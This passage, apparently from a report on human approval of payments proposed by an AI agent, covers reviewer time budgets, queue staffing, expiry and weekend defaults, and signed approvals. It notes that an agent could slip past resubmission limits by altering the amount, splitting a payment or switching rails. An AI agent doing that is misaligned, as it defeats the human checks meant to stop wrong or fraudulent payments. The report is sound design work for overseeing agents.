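| Short description to exact details | 7.1 seconds | 11.7 points | $410 | $1,500 | $11,800 |
| Exact details to full log | 15.2 seconds | 10.8 points | $940 | $2,800 | $19,300 |
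| Short description to full log | 22.3 seconds | 22.5 points | $660 | $2,100 | $15,400 |

For the $240,000 payment, using the log instead of the short description saves about $135 per review, or about $126 after subtracting the cost of false refusals at $200 each. The reviewer's wages hardly matter for a payment this large. The break-even amounts are much more sensitive to the error rate. If only 1 request in 2,000 were wrong, every figure in the table would be ten times as high. If the company recovered nothing from a mistaken payment, every figure would halve.

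These calculations illustrate a method and should not be used to set actual limits. Hossain and colleagues varied the information on the screen, not the time people had, so nobody knows how many errors the same volunteers would have caught with another 22 seconds to look at the short description. They might have caught none, because it lacked the facts they needed. People also missed fewer errors with the summary screen than with the log, and took less time. Half the study's requests were unsafe, a far larger share than at a payment gate.

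The formula also leaves out fatigue. The volunteers' average workload score was 27 with the short description and 44 with the log, on a scale where higher means more demanding. A reviewer who works that hard on one request may have less attention for the next.

### What a countdown does

Experiments that impose time limits are a better way to learn about their effects. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) describes one in which people used sets of logical rules to prescribe medicines to imaginary sick aliens. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but weaker one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw the advice at once, while others had to answer before seeing it and could then change their answer.

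In the main experiment of 316 people, half the groups worked with two timers on screen. One covered the whole 20-minute session. The other showed a recommended 60 seconds for each puzzle and turned red at zero, but people could continue after that.

| When people saw the advice | Timer | Time per puzzle | Agreed with wrong or weaker advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | No | 76 seconds | 41% | 77% |
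| At once | Yes | 41 seconds | 59% | 74% |
| After their own answer | No | 79 seconds | 36% | 79% |
| After their own answer | Yes | 55 seconds | 44% | 76% |

When people saw the advice immediately, the timer nearly halved the time they took and made them much more likely to follow bad advice. Their accuracy, which was scored with half credit for choosing a weaker medicine, fell by only three points. A manager who tracked only speed and accuracy would have called the timer a success. At a payment gate, the damage would be even harder to detect because so few requests are wrong.

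In a smaller experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 159 people, timers switched on and off every five minutes. Agreement with bad advice did not clearly increase when the timers were on, apparently because people who had worked with a timer kept hurrying after it disappeared. If reviewers do the same, a countdown that appears only in the busiest hour could make them hurry for the rest of the day.

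Time pressure can make experts rely more on an AI too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. A ten-second countdown ran for half the images each time. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), their average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it.

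The experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice in 19 of 280 cases both with and without the countdown. In those cases, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With only 19 cases in each condition, this difference could easily be misleading. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that real pathologists feel pressure from the number of cases waiting, not from a fixed countdown. The same is probably true of payment reviewers. A target of 30 decisions an hour may hurry them as much as a clock on the screen.

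Earlier research is divided, and some experiments found that people relied on automation less when time was short. Swaroop and colleagues describe one in which people answered before seeing the AI's advice and then had little time to reconsider, so they usually kept their own answers. This suggests that a time limit makes people favour whatever answer they already have in mind. At a payment gate, reviewers see the agent's proposal from the start, so a reviewer in a hurry will probably lean towards approving it.

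People don't always use extra time well. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake took longer over their decisions but tended to follow wrong AI advice more often. A reviewer worried about a $240,000 request might likewise spend five minutes rereading the invoice when the problem is elsewhere. The company needs to decide what the reviewer should do with the time before deciding how much to allow.

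### Forced pauses and deciding first

If a countdown makes people careless, making them wait might help. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this by asking 199 people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in photographs of meals and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. The others used one of three designs, which showed the suggestion after a 30-second wait, after they had given their own answer, or only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

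When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion straight away followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. With the interruptions, they followed it 48% of the time and were right 27% of the time. People without AI were right 49% of the time on the same meals, so the interruptions undid only part of the harm from bad advice. The interruptions made no significant difference to overall performance, because the AI was usually right. People also found these designs more complex.

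Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three interruptions. This weakens the case for a forced wait, because asking people to answer first may do as much good without making them sit idle. During the 30-second wait, people could also see the photograph and form their own view before the suggestion appeared. A wait with nothing to examine would probably achieve little.

Where the pause comes also matters. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested a ten-second pause after people saw an AI's recommendation, but only when their trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10. The pause reduced their reliance on wrong advice and improved their final decisions. When trust was low, the study also tested a ten-second "AI is thinking" message before the recommendation, meant to stop people from dismissing good advice, but it didn't help. A payment reviewer who has approved hundreds of correct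 requests is more like the high-trust participants.

A pause that is too long also causes problems. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes earlier work on deliberate delays in which people skimmed when there was too little friction and found it a burden when there was too much. A payment reviewer who has to wait 30 seconds on every request can open another window and come back when the approval button works. The gate would then record 30 seconds of viewing even though the reviewer had not read the request.

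Asking reviewers to decide before they see the agent's advice is awkward at a payment gate, because the payment request is itself that advice, and a reviewer can't judge a payment without knowing what it is. The gate can still get an independent answer about part of it. For a very large payment, it could show the original invoice and ask the reviewer to type in the amount owed before it displays the amount on the payment order. The payment service would then compare the two. This would catch the German invoice for 2.400,00 that an agent had turned into $240,000, but it would not catch a changed account number. Nobody seems to have tested the idea on payment staff.

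### Looking longer or looking further

The value of extra time depends on what it allows a reviewer to look up. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) measured the effect of lookups in October 2026, using an AI model as the reviewer. The model checked short briefs that gave three financial figures for each of three companies. Each brief in this part of the test contained one deliberate error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter or two swapped digits. The model could look up lines in the companies' official filings one at a time, and nine lookups were enough to check every figure.

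| Lookups allowed | Share of wrong figures caught and corrected |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

Each row comes from 25 faulty briefs. With no lookups, the reviewer caught no errors, even though it could reread the brief as often as it liked. With one lookup, it caught twice as many errors as it would have by choosing a line at random. It caught every error only when it had the complete set of lookups.

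These rates can also go into the cost formula. The test's instructions counted each lookup as three minutes, which is $3 of a payment reviewer's time. With the same invented error rate and recovery rate as before, and no cost for false refusals, one lookup would pay for itself on transfers above $3,750. Doing all nine would be better than doing one on transfers above about $14,100. Three lookups would never be the best choice, because they cost three times as much as one and catch only 50% more errors. These results come from an AI reviewer checking financial briefs, so a company can't use them to set its real limits for payments, but they show why cutting a checklist in half to save time can be a poor compromise.

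Lijo also tested what happens when a reviewer thinks errors are rarer than they are. In these trials, 30% of the briefs contained an error. When the instructions gave the true rate, the reviewer checked every line and no wrong figure got through. When the stated rate was 3%, the reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews with that warning, the reviewer noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

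The errors got through because the reviewer hadn't looked up the lines that would have exposed them. It corrected the figure in all 20 reviews where it did look up such a line. The experiment provides no direct evidence about people, but payment staff could easily form the same false impression, since a reviewer who handles only some of the queue could go weeks without seeing a wrong request.

### How long a search should last

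Lijo also adapts an old result from search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden objects, to work out how long checking should take. Suppose an error that is visible on the screen takes an average of *k* seconds to find, and that the chance of still having missed it falls exponentially, so *m*(*t*) = e^(−*t*/*k*). Leave out false refusals and delay. The reviewer should then stop when one more second removes less expected loss than it costs in wages, which happens at

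*t* = *k* × ln[ *p* × *V* × (1 − *r*) / (*k* × *c*) ].

The fraction is the expected loss if nobody checks, divided by the cost of searching for *k* seconds. If it is below 1, checking for any length of time costs more than it saves.

Suppose *k* is 30 seconds, another invented figure, and the other numbers stay the same. The formula then gives about 2 minutes of searching for a $10,000 payment, about 3.1 minutes for a $100,000 payment and about 3.5 minutes for the $240,000 payment. Because of the logarithm, multiplying either the payment or the error rate by ten adds only 69 seconds. A company therefore doesn't need to allow an hour of reading time for its largest payments.

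The formula can also be used to calculate the cost of overconfidence. A reviewer who believes that 1 request in 2,000 is wrong, when the true rate is 1 in 200, will stop 69 seconds too early. This saves $1.15 in wages but adds $4.50 in expected losses, a net cost of $3.35 per review, or about $50,000 over 15,000 reviews a year. A reviewer who believes that 1 in 20 is wrong will spend 69 seconds too long but catch a few more errors, at a net cost of about $0.70 per review. Overestimating the error rate therefore costs less than underestimating it, at least until it leads to more false refusals.

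The formula's weak point is the assumption that a reviewer who looks long enough will see every error. Looking longer won't reveal that an account number belongs to a thief, so *m*(*t*) may hardly fall after the first minute. The formula can guide how long the reviewer spends at the screen, but a call is also needed.

### Time budgets for three classes of transfer

The table applies this to the invented company's 60 daily reviews, assuming that only the $240,000 payment both exceeds $50,000 and goes to a new or changed account. The times are starting points, and the company should adjust them once it has tested its own reviewers.

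| Class of transfer | Payments a day | Expected time at the screen | What can hold up approval | Control on timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 or less to a familiar account, with a paperwork problem, a possible duplicate or a high running total | 26 | 2 minutes | A missing document or an unanswered question | None |
| More than $50,000 to a familiar account | 21 | 3 minutes | An unusual amount or a mismatch with the invoice | Approve button inactive for 20 seconds |
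| Any amount to a new or changed account | 13 | 4 minutes, plus about 10 for a phone call | Nobody has confirmed the account | Approve button locked until someone records the call |

The expected times are for planning. A reviewer who needs eight minutes for an unusual payment should take them, and the screen should not change colour or show a warning after the expected three minutes. Together, the 60 reviews need about 2.8 hours at the screen and 2.2 hours of phone calls. If the busiest hour has the same mix as the rest of the day, its 30 requests need about two and a half hours of work. A manager with one reviewer could fit them into the hour by allowing two minutes each, but that would leave no time for calls and would put the reviewer under the kind of pressure that made people follow bad advice.

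A minimum viewing time makes most sense for large payments to familiar accounts. The amount, the invoice and the payment history are all on the screen, and the main danger is that a reviewer recognises the supplier and approves the payment without reading them. The 20-second minimum is a judgement, since no experiment has tested a minimum viewing time at a payment gate. It is slightly longer than people needed for the short description in the four-screen study, so anyone who decides faster has almost certainly skipped some of the facts. It won't delay a careful reviewer who takes three minutes. Even if it delayed all 21 payments by the full 20 seconds, it would cost the company $7 a day.

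The 20-second minimum should start once all the evidence has loaded. It should delay only the approve button, because a reviewer who spots a fraud in five seconds must be able to refuse at once. The company should drop the minimum if reviewers start approving at 21 seconds, because that would mean they were waiting for the button instead of reading.

For small payments with a paperwork problem, a forced pause is more likely to annoy people than to help, because the reviewer already has to open the documents to answer a specific question, such as whether two invoices are for the same delivery. For new and changed accounts, a pause would add nothing because the button is already locked.

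A countdown is most harmful for these new and changed accounts. A reviewer waiting for a supplier to call back would watch the time run out and might look for a reason to skip the call, which would help the thief in the example. The gate should instead show the real deadline as a fixed date and time, with the cost of missing it, such as "Interest starts Tuesday: $80 a day". If a bank's cut-off is close, the software can alert a supervisor instead of hurrying the reviewer, and the supervisor can find another reviewer or agree to pay late.

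## Staffing the queue and deciding what happens when nobody answers

The time a request spends waiting in the queue counts against its time budget. Suppose the invented company's agent submits a wire at 4:35 p.m. to a bank with a 5:00 p.m. cut-off. If the decision takes three minutes and release takes ten, a reviewer has to open the request by 4:47. Whether anyone does depends on how many reviewers are working and how many requests arrived first.

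### How long requests wait in the busiest hour

The usual way to estimate the wait is the Erlang C formula, named after a Danish telephone engineer. It needs the number of requests that arrive per hour (*λ*), the number one reviewer can finish per hour (*μ*) and the number of reviewers (*c*). In the company's busiest hour, 30 requests arrive and each takes about three minutes at the screen, so *λ* is 30 and *μ* is 20. The load, *a* = *λ*/*μ*, is 1.5, which means the requests keep one and a half people busy on average. The chance that a new request has to wait is

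*P* = *X* / (1 + *a* + … + *a*^(*c*−1)/(*c*−1)! + *X*), where *X* = (*a*^*c*/*c*!) × *c*/(*c* − *a*).

With two reviewers, *X* is 4.5 and *P* is 4.5/7, or 64%. The mean wait is *P*/(*cμ* − *λ*), and the chance of waiting longer than *t* hours is *P* × e^(−(*cμ* − *λ*)*t*).

| Work per request | Reviewers | Share of time they are busy | Mean wait | Requests waiting over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
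| 3 minutes (screen only) | 1 | Overloaded | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |
| 3 minutes (screen only) | 2 | 75% | 3.9 minutes | 12% |
| 3 minutes (screen only) | 3 | 50% | 28 seconds | 0.2% |
| 5 minutes (with phone calls) | 2 | Overloaded | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |
| 5 minutes (with phone calls) | 3 | 83% | 7.0 minutes | 26% |
| 5 minutes (with phone calls) | 4 | 63% | 64 seconds | 1.6% |

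With two reviewers and no calls, the 4:35 wire has about a 9% chance of still being unopened at 4:47.

The phone calls about new and changed accounts bring the average to about five minutes per request, so two reviewers can't keep up. *Queue & AI* (2026) states that a queue is stable only if the average demand for human attention stays below capacity. The company could add a third or fourth reviewer for that hour, but it would probably do better to give the calls to a colleague outside the queue, who can start dialling as soon as the request arrives.

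A single reviewer would finish 20 of the 30 requests in the hour, leaving ten waiting, or another half hour of work. This would happen whenever one of two reviewers was off sick, so the company needs a trained substitute even if it never hires a third person. A third reviewer for the busiest hour costs about $15,000 a year at $60 an hour. Reducing pressure on the reviewers is a better reason to spend the money than shortening the wait, since most supplier payments can wait four minutes without harm.

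### When the formula fails

Erlang C assumes that requests arrive independently and at random, and that handling times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If every review took exactly three minutes, the mean wait would be about half as long. The formula also assumes the queue has been running for some time, so an hour-long rush that starts with an empty queue will produce somewhat shorter waits than the formula predicts.

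It also assumes that reviewers' speed and accuracy don't depend on how many requests are waiting. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), which models people checking an AI system's work, makes a similar assumption and proposes adding fatigue next, since a growing backlog could make people slower or less accurate.

An agent is more likely to break the assumption of random arrivals than any of the others. It can easily prepare all 30 payments overnight and submit them at 9:00 a.m. If two reviewers took exactly three minutes per request, the average wait would be 21 minutes and the last two requests would wait 42. A third reviewer would only cut the average to 13.5 minutes. If the payment service released the agent's requests to the queue one at a time, every two minutes, the same two reviewers could open each request as soon as it arrived.

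Spreading requests over the whole day would help even more. If sixty requests arrived at random over eight hours, or 7.5 an hour, one reviewer could handle them with a mean wait of 1.8 minutes, again without the phone calls. Invoices usually arrive weeks before they are due, so the company may be able to reduce the load in its busiest hour just by having the agent submit payments earlier.

If a company can't change when payments arrive for review, it can schedule reviewers to match. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib et al., 2026) simulated fraud review on Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. Banks there may hold a suspicious payment for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, and in the simulation the payment goes through if nobody has reviewed it by then. When analysts' hours were spread evenly over the day, 52% of held payments reached the time limit unreviewed. When the same number of hours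 followed the pattern of arrivals, only 2% did. The exact figures won't carry over to a payables department because they depend on assumptions about review times and analysts' accuracy, but a company can still easily schedule reviewers' breaks outside its busiest hour.

### Should the gate send fewer payments when reviewers are busy?

A more radical response to a long queue is to raise the threshold for human review. Researchers have studied this in a field called learning to defer, in which software learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person. Early work often ignored how many cases a person could handle.

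*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) criticises fixed thresholds for ignoring changes in reviewer capacity. Its method sends a post to a moderator only if the harm a review could avoid outweighs the delay it would add for other posts. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard et al., 2026) derives a similar rule for a language model backed by experts. The model passes a question to an expert when the expected loss from a wrong answer outweighs the expert's time plus the delay to later questions. That delay grows with the backlog, so the threshold changes during the day.

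Zeimarani and colleagues compared a rule that adjusts to the queue with a fixed one. With a full team of six analysts, the fixed rule did better, losing 12% of the money at stake compared with 22%. With three analysts, 77% of the fixed rule's alerts expired unread, compared with 12% for the queue-based rule. Cutting the team from six to three reduced the share of stolen money caught before it left the victim's bank from 57% to 24% under the fixed rule, and from 52% to 40% under the queue-based rule. Total losses with three analysts were about equal, but only because the fixed rule also stopped thieves from moving money onward through other banks, which a single company can't do.

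A payment gate should be cautious about loosening its threshold when the queue is busy. At an error rate of 1 in 200 and with half the money recovered, releasing the $240,000 payment unread costs $600 on average, while adding it to the queue delays a few other payments by minutes. These models also give the software only two or three choices, and it cannot choose to postpone a payment until the next day. Most supplier payments can wait a day, so a busy gate can postpone them without lowering its standards. Loosening the threshold would also give a thief a reason to flood the company with invoices. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats flooding attacks on human reviewers as an established problem.

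The same work does give a reason to keep the queue short. In its tests and model of coding agents, sending everything to a reviewer who tires was less safe than sending a selection. The company should decide which requests need review when it sets the gate's rules, not when a backlog has already built up.

### Matching requests to reviewers

In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) studied how to assign cases to analysts. They simulated teams of nine fraud analysts reviewing bank account applications, with a limit on how many cases each analyst could take. One model estimated how likely each analyst was to judge a given case correctly, and a second program then assigned the cases to get the most value from the whole team. The method reduced the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% on average, although in one of the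 six scenarios it did no better than assigning cases at random.

If one analyst is better than everyone else at everything, a system with no workload limits would send that person every case. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) argues that the best analyst should instead take the hardest cases, where colleagues are most likely to err. Alves and colleagues warn that the best analyst's results will then look worse, and suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases so that managers can compare people fairly.

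The invented company has too little data for any of this. If three reviewers split 75 wrong requests a year evenly, each would see 25 and miss about five, which is far too few to learn who is good at what. The company can instead send new and changed accounts to its most experienced reviewer.

### Which request to open first

Reviewing the largest payment first makes sense in Brazil's system, where an unreviewed payment goes through when its time runs out. At a gate where an unanswered payment stays unpaid, the $240,000 is safe while it sits in the queue, so the amount at risk is a poor guide to how soon to review a payment, though it is a good guide to how carefully to review it.

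The gate should instead sort requests by the latest time at which a reviewer can start, which is the deadline minus the time for release and the expected decision time. Suppose three requests are waiting at 4:35 p.m.:

| Request | Latest start | Cost of missing it |
|---|---|---|
| $240,000 to Marlow Castings by FedNow | Several days away | $80 a day |
| $60,000 wire, no discount | 4:47 p.m. today | $20 a day |
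| $30,000 wire with a 2% discount that ends today | 4:47 p.m. today | $600 |

The discounted wire should go first, then the $60,000 transfer, and then Marlow Castings, although the phone call to Marlow Castings should already be under way. Sorting by amount would reverse this order.

The best order for answering requests can be hard to compute. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) studied several agents that need answers from one busy person. They proved that no method of scoring each request separately always gives the best order, because the right choice depends on everything else in the queue. Their own method compares requests in pairs. Across 864 simulated cases, it came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average and beat three common rules for when to ask by 18% to 31%. Part of the difficulty comes from agents that can keep looking for an answer while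 they wait. The company's situation is close to a simpler case, in which only the person can answer and the agents have no other work to do. In that case, the best order is to take the request with the highest cost of delay first.

They also let an agent withdraw a question it no longer needs answered. A payment gate can safely allow this, since withdrawing a request moves no money. If the agent finds that a supplier has cancelled an invoice, it should remove the request from the queue and note this in the log.

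Sorting by deadline has side effects. An agent that submits late gets reviewed first, so the company should track late submissions and fix their cause. A payment with a distant deadline can stay at the bottom for days, so anything that has waited a full working day should move up. When there are too few reviewers, strict deadline order can make everything late, because reviewers keep starting requests that are about to miss their cut-off while the next ones run out of time. At that point a supervisor should choose which payments to give up on for the day.

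Hospitals have met similar problems with software that moves urgent scans to the front of a radiologist's queue. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, calculated that the software helps most in busy, short-staffed departments. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) estimated that adding a fourth radiologist to a team of three would reduce the time saved to almost nothing. It also found that as the software flags more scans, false alarms start to jump ahead of patients who are ill. An "urgent" label on payments would lose its value in the same way if the agent could apply it freely.

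### What happens when nobody answers

An unanswered request should expire unpaid. *SARC* (2026), a design framework for controlling AI agents, requires this whenever no one can respond in time. It points out that if silence counts as approval, human review disappears when reviewers are overloaded. Its worked example holds purchase orders of €50,000 or more for 600 seconds and denies them if nobody responds.

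A ten-minute limit would be too short for the invented company. A request that takes three minutes to read has to reach a reviewer within seven minutes, and with two reviewers in the busiest hour, about 20% of requests would wait longer than that. The gate would reject up to six payments that nobody had looked at, nearly all of them correct. With three reviewers, fewer than 1% of requests would wait more than seven minutes. According to the framework, a company can't choose its escalation rules separately from its staffing.

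The opposite mistake is to set no limit. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* lists this as a common error because the agent can stall indefinitely. It recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default, and monitoring the queue's length. Stripe's 14-day limit avoids an endless wait but would leave most suppliers unpaid long past the due date.

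For the $240,000 payment, the company could use this schedule, with invented times:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2:00 p.m. | The request enters the queue, and a colleague starts trying to reach the supplier. |
| 3:00 p.m. | If nobody has opened the request, the gate alerts a named second reviewer. |
| 4:30 p.m. | The gate alerts the finance supervisor and shows the cost of waiting. |
| 6:00 p.m. | The reviewers go home, the request expires and the money stays in the account. |
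| 9:00 a.m., next business day | The payment service creates a new request from current records. |
| Two business days before interest starts | The supervisor assigns the request to a reviewer first thing in the morning. |

Each alert should go to one named person, because a message to a whole team lets everyone assume somebody else will answer. It should also arrive early enough for a proper review, because an alert five minutes before a cut-off encourages hasty approval.

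For the new request, the payment service has to read the account number, invoice status and payee verification result again, and mark anything that differs from the day before. Another employee may have paid the invoice by hand overnight, or the supplier may have called to report that someone broke into its email. The service can carry over the record of a completed phone call. The old request's approve button must stop working, or two people could approve the same payment from two screens.

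### The cost of paying late and the cost of paying unread

Both costs grow with the size of the payment, so the comparison comes out the same for a $5,000 invoice as for a $500,000 one. If a payment is wrong with probability *p*, the company recovers a share *r* of a lost payment, reviewers miss a share *m* of errors and late interest is *i* per day, then waiting for a review is cheaper than paying without one for up to

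*p* × (1 − *r*) × (1 − *m*) / *i* days.

Waiting for a reviewer saves money on average until the interest lost to the delay exceeds the loss that review is expected to prevent. At the company's error rate of 1 in 200, with half the money from wrong transfers recovered and reviewers missing one error in five, review prevents an expected loss of 0.2% of the transfer amount. At 1% interest a month, that equals the interest lost in six days.

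Suppose 10% of the year's 15,000 requests go unanswered. If the gate paid them all, it would release about 7.5 wrong payments averaging $50,000. Reviewers would have caught six of those, so the extra loss after recoveries would be about $150,000. If the gate paid them all a day late, the interest would be at most $25,000, and less because many would still be on time. These figures leave out the harm to relations with suppliers, who may demand payment in advance or stop shipping if payments are often late. A company that regularly lets 10% of its requests expire needs more reviewers, whatever its default.

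### When not paying also does irreversible harm

Not paying by default when nobody answers can be unsafe. The clearest example is a margin call, a broker's demand for more cash or securities from a customer who has borrowed to invest. FINRA's *Know What Triggers a Margin Call* explains that a broker doesn't have to grant extra time to meet a deposit requirement, and must sell assets in the account if the money doesn't arrive. The *margin call* entry on Investor.gov, a US government site, warns that a broker may sell even before the deadline it gave. The customer can't undo the sale if prices recover the next day.

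Suppose a different company's agent proposes a $300,000 deposit to its broker, and a forced sale without it would cost $60,000 (both figures are invented). If the company would recover half of a mistaken payment, letting the request expire makes sense only if the chance of error is above 40%. The chance will be far lower for a deposit to a broker's long-standing account, so letting unanswered requests expire, which protects supplier payments, would harm this company.

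The company's treasurer could approve deposits to that one broker account in advance, up to a daily limit, for the next three months. If nobody answers a request by a set time, the payment service would release the deposit under the treasurer's approval. The exception should cover only an account the company has confirmed and used before, because otherwise a thief could send a fake margin call with a new account number and wait for the deadline to pass. The company should also keep spare cash with the broker to make deposits less urgent.

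Very few supplier payments qualify for such an exception. A supplier's threat to stop deliveries may be serious, but the supplier can usually resume them later, and somebody can phone to ask for another day.

### Nights and weekends

In February 2016, hackers tried to steal $951 million from the Bangladesh central bank's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (Fortune, 2016). They sent the orders on a Thursday, and the New York Fed sent two messages that day about "doubtful" payment instructions. Bangladesh's weekend falls on Friday and Saturday. The central bank's office was thinly staffed and had a printer fault, and it took two days to detect the fraud, according to the magazine Financial Advisor.

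By then it was the weekend in New York. Bangladesh Bank emailed and faxed a stop order and phoned on both Saturday and Sunday without reaching anyone, as Financial Advisor also reported. About $81 million went to the Philippines, and most of it disappeared. The Daily Star quoted a US politician who, citing press reports, asked why New York had requested reconfirmation of all 35 orders but executed five before any reply came. If those reports are right, somebody had noticed the problem, but the money left because nothing held the orders until a reply came. The New York Fed later reportedly set up a 24-hour hotline (Business News BD, repeating other outlets).

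FedNow never closes, so this could happen again every weekend. The simplest protection is to release supplier payments only while reviewers are at work. The agent can keep reading invoices and preparing requests at night, but the payment service holds them until morning. The hold should also cover the 340 daily payments that skip the gate, since nobody would be there to notice if the agent started paying the wrong people at 2 a.m.

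Paying someone to be on call is often poor value for supplier payments. Suppose five requests of $50,000 each accrue interest from Friday evening to Monday morning, at a total cost of $250. A reviewer on standby for those 62 hours at an assumed $10 an hour costs $620. That reviewer would also be making decisions from a phone, with no way to reach the supplier's accounts department. A company with margin calls or other urgent weekend payments does need cover, with a second person to take over if the first doesn't answer.

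Zeimarani and colleagues note that Brazil caps Pix transfers from personal accounts at R$1,000 between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m. unless the customer has raised the limit. A company that must pay at night could limit its losses with a similar cap and require daytime approval to change it.

### The last half-hour before a cut-off

A reviewer who opens a request at 4:48 p.m. knows that a careful review will miss the 5:00 p.m. cut-off. Nobody seems to have measured how payment reviewers behave under such a deadline, but in tests by Swaroop and colleagues, timers made people follow bad advice more often, and a bank's known cut-off puts reviewers under similar time pressure.

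The company can set its own earlier cut-off for new requests. A wire to a changed account may need ten minutes in the queue, 14 for the screen and the phone call, and ten for release, so the agent would have to submit it by about 4:25. Later requests automatically go to the next business day, so the reviewer never has to decide whether to hurry. Only a supervisor should be able to make an exception, after weighing the harm from a day's delay against the risk. The employee who wants the payment sent shouldn't be able to press the reviewer directly.

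### Resubmitting a refused payment

An agent told to pay an invoice may try again after a refusal. If each reviewer independently misses one wrong payment in five, a wrong payment has a 36% chance of being approved within two attempts, 49% within three and 67% within five. Real reviewers' mistakes are not fully independent, but repeated attempts still weaken the gate, and they take up time in the queue. *SARC* notes that an agent which keeps proposing forbidden actions wastes the reviewers' attention, and suggests telling the agent the rules in advance so that it proposes fewer of them.

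The company needs a firm limit as well, and the payment service should enforce it:

- After a refusal, the agent may submit the payment once more, and only if a relevant record has changed, such as a corrected invoice or a newly confirmed account.
- The second request goes to the reviewer who refused the first, or to a supervisor if that person is away.
- After a second refusal, only an employee can reopen the payment.
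- A refusal for suspected fraud blocks every payment to that account until the finance team has investigated.

The service should recognise a repeated payment by its invoice and its destination account. If it compared whole payment orders, the agent could get around the limit by changing the amount by a dollar, splitting the payment in two or switching from FedNow to a wire. The agent could do this without bad intent, because agents normally respond to a failure by trying a slightly different action.

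An expired request doesn't count as a refusal, because no one has judged the payment. It can return to the queue each business day without using up the agent's second attempt. After three expiries in a row, the gate should alert the finance supervisor, who can assign the payment to someone or find out why the reviewers keep running out of time.

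## Safeguards between approval and release

After a reviewer clicks "Pay $240,000.00 to account ending 7730", the payment service still has to send the order to the bank. Before it does, someone could change the order, or the company could discover that the approval was a mistake. The service could also send the order twice. Software can easily prevent altered and duplicate payments, but catching a mistaken approval takes another person or more time.

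### Tying the approval to one payment

A weak gate records an approval as a mark against a request, such as "request 5182: approved". If the agent, a clerk or an intruder then edits the request, the mark stays in place and the bank pays whatever the request now contains. A better gate ties the approval to the contents of the order:

1. Before the reviewer sees the request, the payment service saves a copy of the order. The copy includes the payee's legal name, the full account number, the amount and currency, the account to be debited, the payment rail and the invoice number.
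2. The service calculates a fingerprint of the copy, which is a short code that a mathematical function produces from the text. Changing one digit of the account number gives a completely different code.
3. When the reviewer approves, the service creates an approval record containing the fingerprint, the reviewer's name, a unique payment reference and an expiry time. It signs the record with a secret key. The agent has no access to the key, so it can't forge an approval.
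4. Just before release, the service calculates the fingerprint again from the order it is about to send. It continues only if the two fingerprints match, the signature is valid, and the approval is unexpired and unused.
5. In a single database operation, the service marks the approval as used and records that it is sending the payment. If two copies of the software try this at the same moment, only one can succeed.
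6. The service sends the order to the bank with the payment reference.

If the fingerprints differ, the approval is void, and the changed order has to go to a reviewer as a new request.

*APEX* (2026), a design for agents that pay for access to online services, uses a similar signed token. The token holds a reference, an amount and an expiry time, and the software marks the reference "consumed" after one use. The token doesn't list a payee, which an approval for a bank transfer must include.

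The Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for purchases by AI agents, uses signed "mandates" that authorise narrowly defined actions and expire at a stated time. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) addresses replay, in which someone reuses a genuine mandate. A reused mandate still has a valid signature and may not have expired, so the service also has to record which approvals it has used.

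An approval should last only as long as the release requires, because the longer it lasts, the more likely it is that the facts behind it have changed. If the payment leaves at once, ten minutes is plenty. If the company holds the payment overnight, the approval should expire shortly after the hold ends.

### Preventing a retry from paying twice

Suppose the service sends the $240,000 order and the connection fails before the bank replies. The bank may never have received the order, or it may already have paid. Software often retries after a lost connection, which could send another $240,000.

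If the service can't tell whether a payment went through, it should mark the payment "outcome unknown" and ask the bank whether it has an order with that payment's reference. If the bank has no record of the order, the service can send the same order again under the same reference. If the bank can't give a clear answer, an employee should call it. Reusing the reference prevents a double payment only if the bank rejects orders that repeat a reference. The company should ask the bank whether it does this, then test it by sending two $1 payments with the same reference.

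Retrying a payment without checking whether the first attempt went through could be expensive. Suppose the bank's reply goes missing for 1 payment in 1,000, and in half of those cases the bank has already paid (both figures are invented). The company makes 100,000 payments a year, so it would pay about 50 invoices twice, which comes to $625,000 a year at its average payment of $12,500. Honest suppliers would return most of it, but someone would have to find each duplicate and ask for the money back.

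An approval may also expire before anyone knows whether the bank paid. If the gate then created a new request the next morning, as it does for unanswered requests, a reviewer could approve it in good faith. The new request would have a new reference, so the bank would not recognise it as a duplicate. The gate must therefore keep the payment out of the queue until someone knows the outcome.

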